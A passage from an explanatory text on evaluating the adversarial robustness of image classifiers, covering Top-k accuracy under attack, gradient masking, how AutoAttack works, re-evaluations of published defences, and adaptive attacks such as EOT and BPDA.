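Suppose the true class has 0.40 of the votes and five wrong classes have 0.45, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. The true class ranks second, so no Top-1 robustness can be certified. To leave the top five, it would have to fall below all five wrong classes, including the four weakest, which together start with 0.15. With σ at 0.5, a change of size 0.47 could at worst cut the true class to 0.1164 and raise those four to a combined 0.4616. For all four to overtake it, they would need at least four times 0.1164, or 0.4656, so no change of that size or smaller can push the true class out of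 the top five.

The evaluator can only estimate the vote shares, so Jia and colleagues use cautious statistical bounds on them, based on 100,000 noisy copies of each image. For a smoothed ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with changes of L2 size below 0.5, they report certified accuracies of 46.6% for Top-1, 57.8% for Top-3 and 62.8% for Top-5. These changes are small, since a change of size 0.5 spread evenly over a photograph would alter each pixel value by about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale.

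### Which wrong class wins?

Neither Top-1 nor Top-5 accuracy shows which wrong class took first place. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined this using adversarial images from the study of source images described earlier, which covered seven networks and 19,025 photographs. They collected 289,244 cases in which an image made to fool one network also fooled another. In 71.1% of these cases, the new label was already among the top five for the clean photograph, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. If every wrong class were equally likely, the top-five figure would be 0.4%.

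The count given in the study for the 71% is 215,717, which would be 74.6%. This is probably a one-digit typo, since 205,717 would be 71.1%.

The 71% reflects where the new first choice ranked before the attack, whereas Top-5 accuracy under attack depends on where the true label ranks afterwards. For example, an attack on a photo of a dog could move the classifier's second-choice breed to first place and the true breed to fiftieth. That image would count towards the 71% but would be a Top-5 failure.

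Part of the 71% may come from the stopping rule. The researchers checked the images after every step and stopped once an attack had succeeded, which would catch many images just after they crossed the nearest boundary. But an experiment with a different design had a similar result. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan, in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 untargeted white-box attacks on four networks with 1,000 photographs, giving 64,000 altered images. This is where the winning label had ranked on the clean photograph:

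| Rank on the clean photograph | Share of altered images |
|---|---|
| 1st (the attack failed) | 4.7% |
| 2nd | 52.2% |
| 3rd | 12.2% |
| 4th | 5.8% |
| 5th | 3.4% |
| 6th or lower | 21.6% |

In about 77% of successful attacks, the new label came from the original top five. Six of the 16 attack methods look for the smallest change that alters the label, and the other ten use a fixed budget. Even if every successful attack by those six had produced a label from the original top five, at least 58% of the successes by the other ten must have done so too, so stopping at the nearest boundary can't be the whole explanation.

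### Confusing one dog with another

Many of these errors are between similar things. ImageNet has an unusually large number of dog classes, and Ozbulak and colleagues used its class hierarchy to count how often an error stayed within the same group of animals. The last column gives the share that would result if every wrong class were equally likely:

| Group | Classes | Errors that stayed in the group | Share if all wrong classes were equally likely |
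|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The canine photographs were also easier to turn into adversarial images. Each produced about 21 successful transfers, compared with 14 for each of the others. This fits the earlier suspicion about test subsets full of dog breeds, at least for attacks that transfer from one network to another.

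Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that many of these errors are plausible misclassifications rather than adversarial successes. They ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. It should count for less if the test measures the harm an error would do. But all seven networks had told these breeds apart before the attack, so the attack caused the errors, and a test of label stability should count them.

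An evaluator who cares only about larger mistakes can count an error only when the prediction leaves the group. The attack should then aim for that too. If G is the set of classes in the true group, the matching loss is

L_G = (highest logit outside G) − (highest logit inside G)

Regrouping the results of an ordinary attack gives only another loose upper bound, because the attack already succeeds when the classifier predicts a similar wrong breed and isn't designed to push the prediction outside the group.

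Photographs with several objects cause a different problem. Suppose a picture of a desk is labeled "keyboard" but also shows a mouse and a monitor. If an attack moves "mouse" into first place, Top-1 accuracy counts an error although the prediction describes something in the picture. Top-5 accuracy usually still counts the image as correct. But it would also do so if "toaster" came first and "keyboard" second, even though "toaster" is a real error.

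A better solution is to label every object in the picture. *T_kML-AP* (2021) describes attacks on classifiers that return several labels. The untargeted version succeeds only if it removes all the true labels from the top k, so at least k wrong labels must outscore every true one. For the desk, an attack would have to push keyboard, mouse and monitor all out of the top k. This criterion requires complete labels, but ImageNet's standard validation labels name only one class per image.

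### The true label's new rank

Top-1 and Top-5 accuracy measure how often the true label ranks first or among the first five. If the true label's rank on every altered image is published, readers can calculate accuracy for any k and tell a classifier that usually ranks the right answer second from one that ranks it three-hundredth. Like Top-5 accuracy, the ranks depend on the attack's objective, so they describe the images that the attack found rather than the worst possible ones.

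Rank also doesn't show how much probability the network gave the true label. In the FGSM examples from Sen and Dasgupta, a network called DenseNet-161 labelled a tiger shark as a great white shark with a probability of 0.90. Top-5 counts this as correct because the true label came fourth, although its probability was only 0.006. GoogLeNet kept the true label "goldfish" in first place with a probability of just 0.055, which Top-1 counts as correct.

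A targeted attack is more informative when the particular wrong label matters. If an untargeted attack changes the prediction from one kind of terrier to another, that doesn't show that an attacker could change it to a school bus. Targets chosen at random or from the least likely classes test this directly. AutoAttack's targeted attacks instead aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, which works well for finding any error but is a poor test of whether an attacker can choose the label freely. The evaluator should also report how often the network gave the chosen label, because a targeted attack can cause an error without producing the target label.

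### Absolute and relative drops

A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a better classifier. Compare two models on the same images:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 50.0% |
| Second model | 60% | 35% | 25 points | 41.7% |

The second model has the smaller drop by either measure, but it gets fewer images right both before and during the attack. It had less accuracy to lose, and in the extreme case, a program that gives every photograph the same label has a drop of zero. The first model is the better choice for someone who needs correct answers, although the attack spoils a slightly smaller share of the second model's correct answers.

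The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy. It equals the attack success rate if the attack never corrects a mistake, and otherwise the success rate is higher. Suppose a model gets 380 images right before an attack and 30 afterwards, so the relative drop is 92.1%. If five of those 30 were wrong before the attack, then the attack made the model misclassify 355 of the original 380, and the success rate is 93.4%.

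For the New York students, this gives the following results. The first three rows use the Top-1 accuracies from *Adversarial Robustness of ResNet-34 on ImageNet*, where the clean baseline was 70.4%. The remaining rows come from Nishanth2969, where the clean baselines were 76.0% for Top-1 and 94.2% for Top-5.

| Attack and metric | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Relative drop (lowest possible success rate) |
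|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Top-1 | 43.2% | 27.2 points | 38.6% |
| Random-start PGD, Top-1 | 39.6% | 30.8 | 43.8% |
| Targeted PGD, Top-1 | 0.6% | 69.8 | 99.1% |
| FGSM, Top-1 | 6.0% | 70.0 | 92.1% |
| FGSM, Top-5 | 35.4% | 58.8 | 62.4% |
| Momentum FGSM, Top-1 | 0.2% | 75.8 | 99.7% |
| Momentum FGSM, Top-5 | 10.4% | 83.8 | 89.0% |
| Targeted patch, Top-1 | 7.8% | 68.2 | 89.7% |
| Targeted patch, Top-5 | 8.2% | 86.0 | 91.3% |

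The two largest drops in the table are for Top-5, although Top-5 accuracy is never below Top-1 accuracy under the same attack. Before any attack, Top-5 accuracy is 18 points higher, so it can fall further. Relative drops are usually larger for Top-1, as expected, but not for the targeted patch, which left almost no true labels in second to fifth place.

The two metrics can also rank models differently. Sen and Dasgupta ran FGSM on ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet with an epsilon of 0.02:

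| | Top-1, clean | Top-1, FGSM | Top-5, clean | Top-5, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 80.9% | 6.4% | 95.7% | 39.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.7% | 8.9% | 92.3% | 34.1% |

Under attack, GoogLeNet has higher Top-1 accuracy than ResNet-34 but lower Top-5 accuracy. Increasing epsilon to 0.10 lowers ResNet-34's Top-1 accuracy only from 6.4% to 3.1%, but lowers its Top-5 accuracy from 39.5% to 22.4%. Top-5 accuracy can thus still drop noticeably when Top-1 accuracy is too close to zero to fall much further. We can't tell from either ranking which network is more robust, because stronger attacks reduce both metrics to nearly zero for standard networks like these.

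### Accuracy by chance

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives a Top-1 accuracy of 0.1% and a Top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. The New York photographs come from only 100 classes. If a student ignores the network's other 900 outputs, random guessing would give 1% for Top-1 and 5% for Top-5. A Top-5 accuracy of 5% under attack would therefore be ten times the chance level with all 1,000 outputs, but no better than chance with only 100.

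Removing outputs also makes the task easier for a real network. In the second altered version of the seven-class example, A was sixth. If F were ignored, A would move up to fifth and the image would count as correct under Top-5. Clean accuracy can rise for the same reason, so the evaluator has to remeasure the baseline with the same outputs. The attack should also run on the restricted set, or it may waste its budget raising the scores of classes that no longer count.

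Accuracy under attack can fall below chance, because the attacker knows the true label and can steer the network away from it. In two of the student write-ups, PGD reduced Top-1 accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random guessing gives a Top-5 accuracy of 50%, so Top-5 is of little use there.

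## How can a weak attack make a model look robust?

An attack that misses errors within the perturbation budget makes the model look more robust than it is, as random-start PGD did in the New York exercise. An attack can miss errors because of its settings, its loss, or the model's gradients.

### Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size

Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on FGSM alone. Its inventors designed it to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to measure robustness, and many defences score almost perfectly against it.

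A single-step attack such as FGSM fails when the loss near the original image is misleading. Suppose the attacker can change only one pixel value. Raising it by the full budget increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.25. Lowering it reduces the loss to 0.19 at first, but then the loss climbs to 3.0 and the model makes an error. The gradient at the original image is positive, so FGSM raises the value and the model still classifies the image correctly. PGD does the same if it starts from the original image, but a random start may put it past the dip, where lowering the value further increases the loss. Weak forms of adversarial training can produce such misleading gradients. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well.

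An attack can fail because it takes too few steps, even if it takes many. If the budget is eight levels and each step changes a pixel value by at most one level, five steps from the original image can't change any value by more than five. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though one case needed a million. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a threat model shouldn't set a low limit on steps.

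The best step size depends on the model. Croce and Hein attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD, five restarts and a budget of 8/255. These are the robust accuracies for three of them:

| Network | Step of 0.8 levels | Step of 2 levels | Step of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |
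| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% |

A step of 16 levels is as wide as the whole permitted range, so it moves every pixel value to one edge or the other. This is too crude for the first two networks but works better on the third. Croce and Hein suspect that some defences make the loss so irregular that an "informed random search" works better than raising the loss in small steps. An evaluator who tried only the two smaller steps would have overstated the third network's robustness by at least 8.9 points.

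### When the gradient disappears

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has another weakness. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ (summed over the wrong classes i)

where p_y and z_y are the probability and logit of the true class. If the model is almost certain of the true class, 1 − p_y and every pᵢ are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

A small gradient wouldn't by itself weaken an L-infinity attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the true class's logit leads by 3, so the wrong class has a probability of 0.047. If the programmer multiplies both logits by 10, the lead becomes 30 and the wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻¹³. The computer then rounds the true class's probability,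 p_y, to exactly 1, and the first term of the gradient becomes zero. If the original logits are multiplied by 100 instead, the wrong class's probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which the computer stores as zero. Both terms are then zero, so the gradient has no sign and the attack doesn't change the image. Yet all three versions of the classifier assign the same label to any given image, so they are equally easy to fool.

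Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images each time. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the measured robust accuracy much more realistic without changing any of the network's predictions.

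The network classified 81.30% of the full test set correctly without an attack and 78.94% under PGD with cross-entropy. Under PGD with the margin loss, which compares the true logit directly with the highest wrong one, accuracy fell to about 40%, so almost half of the apparent robustness came from rounding.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later remedy, a loss called MIFPE, which keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the two highest. The gap is then always 1, so in the two-class example the wrong class has a probability of 0.27 before the attack, whatever the original scale.

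Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial images exist. Gradient masking can also come from rounding inside the network, activations stuck at their maximum, and functions that jump. For example, a k-winners-take-all layer keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and make the output jump. The gradient describes the slope between jumps but doesn't show where the next jump is.

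Masking can also arise by accident. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues that found masking with TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the method's weighting parameter. An evaluator therefore can't rule out masking just because the defence uses a respected training method.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune it for each model. It combines two versions of Auto-PGD, a boundary attack and a search that uses no gradients.

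Auto-PGD chooses its own step sizes. With 100 steps, it works like this:

1. Start with a step of twice the budget.
2. Take a normal PGD step, but combine 75% of the new move with 25% of the previous one, then project the result back into the budget.
3. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, check the progress. Halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
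4. After halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

With a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16 levels. If only 12 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the step size falls to 8 levels. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later steps refine the best image found. If the attack runs for more steps in total, the checks come proportionally later and the exploration lasts longer.

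Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest. Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the fixed-step version that most often did best. Changing the loss made a bigger difference, as the same fixed-step version reduced accuracy to 50.42% with the margin loss.

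One version of Auto-PGD in AutoAttack uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR) from the previous section:

DLR = (highest wrong logit − z_y) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the true class has a logit of 9.0 and the next two highest logits are 7.5 and 6.8, the DLR loss is −1.5/2.2, or −0.68. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −150/220, which is still −0.68. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. Large logits alone therefore can't make a model look robust to an attack that uses this loss.

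AutoAttack uses a targeted DLR, which replaces the highest wrong logit with that of a chosen class t. The denominator has to change too, because if t were the third-highest class, the numerator would be 6.8 − 9.0 and the denominator 9.0 − 6.8, so the loss would be −1 however the logits moved. Croce and Hein avoid this by subtracting the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, instead of the third alone.

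The targeted attack runs separately against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. An untargeted attack usually pushes an image toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but a class that initially ranks fourth may be easier to reach. On 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, nine targeted runs left fewer images correctly classified than five untargeted runs. On one of those 35 models, the targeted runs lowered measured robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

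Gao, Wang and colleagues found the same with plain 20-step PGD in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022). On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 48.3% with cross-entropy, 49.1% with the untargeted margin loss and 51.4% when they attacked the margin to each target and kept the best result.

The boundary attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and computes the shortest path to it. Suppose the true class's score exceeds the target's by 1.5, and the absolute slopes of that gap with respect to the pixel values add up to 60. Under an L-infinity limit, moving every pixel value by 1.5/60 = 0.025 should close the gap. The real boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new image. An untargeted version would need a separate gradient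 for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore runs FAB on nine target classes as well.

The last part of AutoAttack, Square Attack, needs only the model's output scores. It picks a random square in the image, changes the colours inside it within the budget, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to an error. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image. Because Square Attack never computes a gradient, it can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading.

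AutoAttack then counts an image as broken if any of the four parts broke it. Let c(a, i) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n images, the robust accuracy is

(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ c(a, i)

A researcher who reports only the most successful single attack calculates minₐ (1/n) Σᵢ c(a, i) instead, which is never lower than the accuracy against all the attacks combined. On one CIFAR-10 model, the best single attack, FAB, left 29.10% of the images correctly classified. Combining all four attacks left 26.93%, so 217 of the 10,000 images withstood FAB but were broken by another attack.

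Counting by image also makes defences easier to compare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a paper that calls defence A better against one attack and defence B better against another. A real attacker would use whichever attack works, so only each defence's combined result against both attacks matters.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 lower for eight, and the median gap was about four points. The exception was a model with 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a published figure of 52.81%. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

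Some of the published figures came from a subset of the test images, so the choice of images could explain part of a small fall, but not a fall of 30 points. The results below, all for CIFAR-10, show which attacks were responsible. They include the network by Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
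|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy in training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a point of each other, and the attack without gradients is much weaker. This is normal when gradients work properly.

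Targeted DLR did the most damage to the network with adversarial interpolation training. Results from the same study show how each improvement to the attack reduced its score:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of 2 levels | 71.42% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, steps of 16 levels | 62.52% |
| PGD, untargeted DLR, steps of 16 levels | 46.72% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% |
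| AutoAttack | 36.45% |

Changing the step size lowered the score by about 9 points, changing the loss by about 16, and changing the targets by about 9, so correcting only one of these settings would not have revealed the full drop. All these attacks used at least 100 steps, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

The network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy kept most of its accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but targeted DLR and FAB each reduced its accuracy to zero. The first attack failed because of its loss, since even fixed-step PGD left less than 2% of the images correctly classified when it used the margin loss.

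FAB left the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy. Square Attack was the most effective attack, and with twice as many tries and ten restarts it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. AutoAttack's own result of 18.50% was therefore still far too high.

The re-evaluation changed the order of the models as well as their scores. One defence's accuracy fell from a published 66.9% to 26.93%, well below that of Mądry and colleagues' older network. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' network scored 33.38% at 4/255 in their own tests but 27.6% in the re-evaluation. Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images, but the drop exceeds the margin of error of just under three points, and clean accuracy on their sample was slightly higher than before, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the drop.

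No single part of AutoAttack was reliable on every model. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best one on each model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for targeted DLR. These gaps are a strong reason to use attacks that work in different ways. Running several similar variants of PGD adds much less, because they tend to fail on the same models.

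### Faster attacks and larger ensembles

AutoAttack is slow. An image that survives all of its attacks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries. Gao and colleagues found that the version with targeted attacks took about 100 times as long as 20-step PGD on a small CIFAR-10 network. Their attack tries only a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes and stops as soon as one works. They report comparable results in about 3% of AutoAttack's time.

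The probability margin attack by Xie and colleagues is equally fast. Its loss is the highest wrong probability minus the true one:

L = p_max − p_y

The gradient of this loss is the gradient that makes the true class less likely, weighted by p_y, plus the gradient that makes the leading wrong class more likely, weighted by p_max. While the model still assigns the true class a fairly high probability, the attack mostly lowers that probability. As the leading wrong class becomes more likely, the attack puts more weight on raising its probability.

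The attack runs for 100 steps in two stages. It optimizes only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 steps, then the difference between them for the remaining 75. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks smoothly towards zero.

Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 leading models from RobustBench. Its results were within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every one, at about 3% of the running time. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy was much less consistent, as two of the ImageNet models show:

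| Attack | Swin-L | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 59.47% | 67.55% |
| PGD, MIFPE loss | 57.58% | 62.53% |
| Probability margin attack | 57.35% | 58.65% |
| AutoAttack | 57.26% | 58.31% |

PGD with cross-entropy overstates Swin-L's accuracy by about two points and Mixing's by nine. Mixing would lead by eight points under PGD, instead of the one point measured with AutoAttack. Testing both models with the same weak attack therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

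However, like cross-entropy, the probability margin has a zero gradient when p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0. The 29 models were unlikely to have this problem because they were all adversarially trained networks that had already been tested with AutoAttack. The attack is a good way to save time on similar models, but it shouldn't be the only test of a new kind of defence.

The probability margin attack combined with the targeted version of Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues then combined 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. For Mixing, robust accuracy was 67.07%, compared with 68.06% under AutoAttack. For the other nine models, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

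These small differences suggest that AutoAttack is nearly as strong as current gradient attacks can get on ordinary adversarially trained networks. They don't show that its results are equally close to the true robust accuracy, because all 17 attacks rely on gradients and many are versions of PGD.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses a program to choose which attacks to combine. The program starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the one that breaks the most new images per extra step. If one attack would break 300 new images in 50 steps and another 400 in 100 steps, the program adds the 50-step attack, because it breaks six images per step instead of four. It then recounts without the images already broken to choose the next attack.

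Liu and colleagues built their attack ensembles using two CIFAR-10 models and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences on RobustBench. The ensembles lowered the best known robust accuracy for 29 of the defences and at least matched existing ensembles on all but one. A published AutoAttack result is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy that later attacks often lower, though usually not by much for models of this kind.

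### Checking the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend some simple checks that can expose a weak attack without a better one to compare it with. The easiest is to compare PGD, which takes many steps, with FGSM, which takes one. PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it should fool the classifier on more images. If it doesn't, the step size may be wrong or the code may contain a bug. In the New York exercise, PGD with momentum failed this check by doing slightly worse than FGSM. Plotting the loss for a single image can help find the cause, because the loss should rise at most steps.

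Doubling the number of steps should change the result very little. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack needs more steps. But an attack that is stuck also passes this check. On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, PGD left exactly 78.94% of the images correct with all three step sizes, with or without momentum, because the gradient was zero, so more steps would not have helped. Croce and Hein also found that the loss under fixed-step PGD usually levels off after a few steps, at a lower value than Auto-PGD reaches.

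In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20-step PGD on two adversarially trained networks using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The networks' average losses followed similar paths during the attack and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness, and that the number of steps before each image is misclassified separates the models more clearly.

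However, the comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, at which the networks' robust accuracies were close (72.98% and 75.26%), so similar curves are unsurprising. Loss curves recorded at 0.2 would test the claim more fairly. The study also used a single small network design and did not include AutoAttack.

A larger budget should never raise the model's accuracy, because the attacker can still use every image the smaller budget allowed. If measured accuracy rises as the budget grows, the attack at the larger budget has missed errors that the attack at the smaller budget found. The evaluator can keep the successful images from the smaller budget and count them as errors at the larger one.

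With a very large budget, an attack should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing or below. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, reports a case where this didn't happen. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the image with any other image, so the model should classify every image wrongly. But PGD with momentum and cross-entropy still left a ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy on one dataset. The researchers took this as a sign of gradient masking and worked on improving Auto-PGD instead of trusting the result.

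Finally, gradient attacks should beat random noise and gradient-free attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so its attacks should be at least as strong. For random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about 100 images. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because an average can hide images that only the weaker attack breaks.

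This check would have caught two of the defences from 2020. On the network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, Square Attack left 35.82% of images correctly classified, against 89.48% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks. On MNIST, it beat every gradient attack on eight of nine models, usually by a few percentage points. When Square Attack does better, the gradient attacks have overestimated robustness, but the size of the overestimate varies a lot.

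Recent papers often report such checks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD with 1 to 200 steps on its defended network and finds that accuracy falls as the number of steps or the budget grows. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square Attack left the most images correctly classified, as it should. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. PGD was stronger on every kind of model except the Laplace RFC, and the study concludes that this model has gradient masking.

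A poor gradient-free attack will lose to PGD even if PGD is also performing badly. The kernel study used 16 samples for each estimate, although its images have 784 pixel values, so the estimates were probably rough. Carlini and colleagues note that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune, and that black-box attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues also stress that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. High accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't rule this out either. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that a defence with extra "dummy" classes kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 29.52% under an attack built for that defence. For one version of the defence, PGD and AutoAttack gave similar estimates of robust accuracy (60.64% and 56.80%), but both were far too high.

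## What if standard attacks do not suit the defence being tested?

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, like the one Yu and colleagues designed for the dummy classes. Testing some kinds of defence nearly always requires an adaptive attack. Standard AutoAttack relies on the model giving the same output for the same image every time, and its gradient attacks also rely on the gradient showing how to change that output. A defence that doesn't meet one of these conditions can still be easy to fool.

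### Randomness, rounding and loops

Suppose a defence adds fresh noise to every image before classifying it. The gradient for a given pixel value then changes from run to run. If it averages 0.2 but varies with a standard deviation of 1, a single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time, and PGD moves many pixel values the wrong way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over n runs:

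∇ₓE[L] ≈ (1/n) Σᵣ ∇ₓL(f(Tᵣ(x)), y)

Here Tᵣ is the random processing in run r and f is the classifier. In this example, averaging 20 runs gives the right sign 81% of the time and averaging 128 runs gives it 99% of the time, but the attack's computation is multiplied by the number of runs.

Other defences include a step that has no useful gradient. If a defence rounds each stored pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8, then 130 and 131 both become 128, so the gradient is zero. But 133 becomes 136, so an attacker can still change what the classifier receives. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding to compute the output, but replaces it with a smooth function to compute the gradient. This function often leaves the image unchanged.

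*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies both techniques to defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy on 60 pages was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.3% against one using BPDA. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, although the attacker averaged over only two runs per step. The 95% intervals for JPEG are 28–52% and 2–17%, so 60 pages are enough to show an effect this large.

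A third group of defences runs an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it. Each step may have a usable gradient, but the attacker has to compute the gradient through all of them, and software normally keeps every step's intermediate values in memory to do this. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a defence that runs 1,500 steps and found that the ordinary method ran out of graphics memory after 150. They instead used checkpointing, which saves only the image after each step and recomputes the other values one step at a time when computing the gradient. This gives the same gradient but takes about twice as long.

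All three techniques let the evaluator attack the whole pipeline. An attack on the classifier alone may find a perturbation that the earlier steps remove, which makes the defence look effective against an attacker who does not know about it.

### Thirteen published defences

Tramèr and colleagues examined how well researchers were using these tools. They selected thirteen defences, each illustrating a distinct idea, from papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They reported on all thirteen, so they did not omit any that succeeded.

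Nearly all of the thirteen papers already included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the published figure, and most fell to the level of a baseline model. They contacted the developers of all thirteen defences, and every team that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack. Others had chosen a loss that an attack could maximise without causing an error. For example, suppose three networks vote on the label and the attacker maximises their average loss. Losses of 30, 0.1 and 0.1 have a high average, but two networks still vote for the right label. Losses of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.1 have a much lower average, yet could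 mean two networks are wrong and the attack has succeeded.

One of the thirteen was the k-winners-take-all network, whose robust accuracy fell from a published 52.4% to 8.0% under a long Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks of this kind, which use only the model's outputs, when a loss is hard to differentiate. Another of the thirteen was ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Testing it requires both EOT and an attack that includes the reconstruction. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists it with 94% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

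All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined failed, which is good evidence that including an adaptive attack and passing peer review did not make a robustness figure reliable. They chose the defences for variety, so the result can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail.

### DiffPure and its 512 images

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It first adds random noise to the picture, then removes the noise in many small steps, and finally passes the result to an ordinary classifier:

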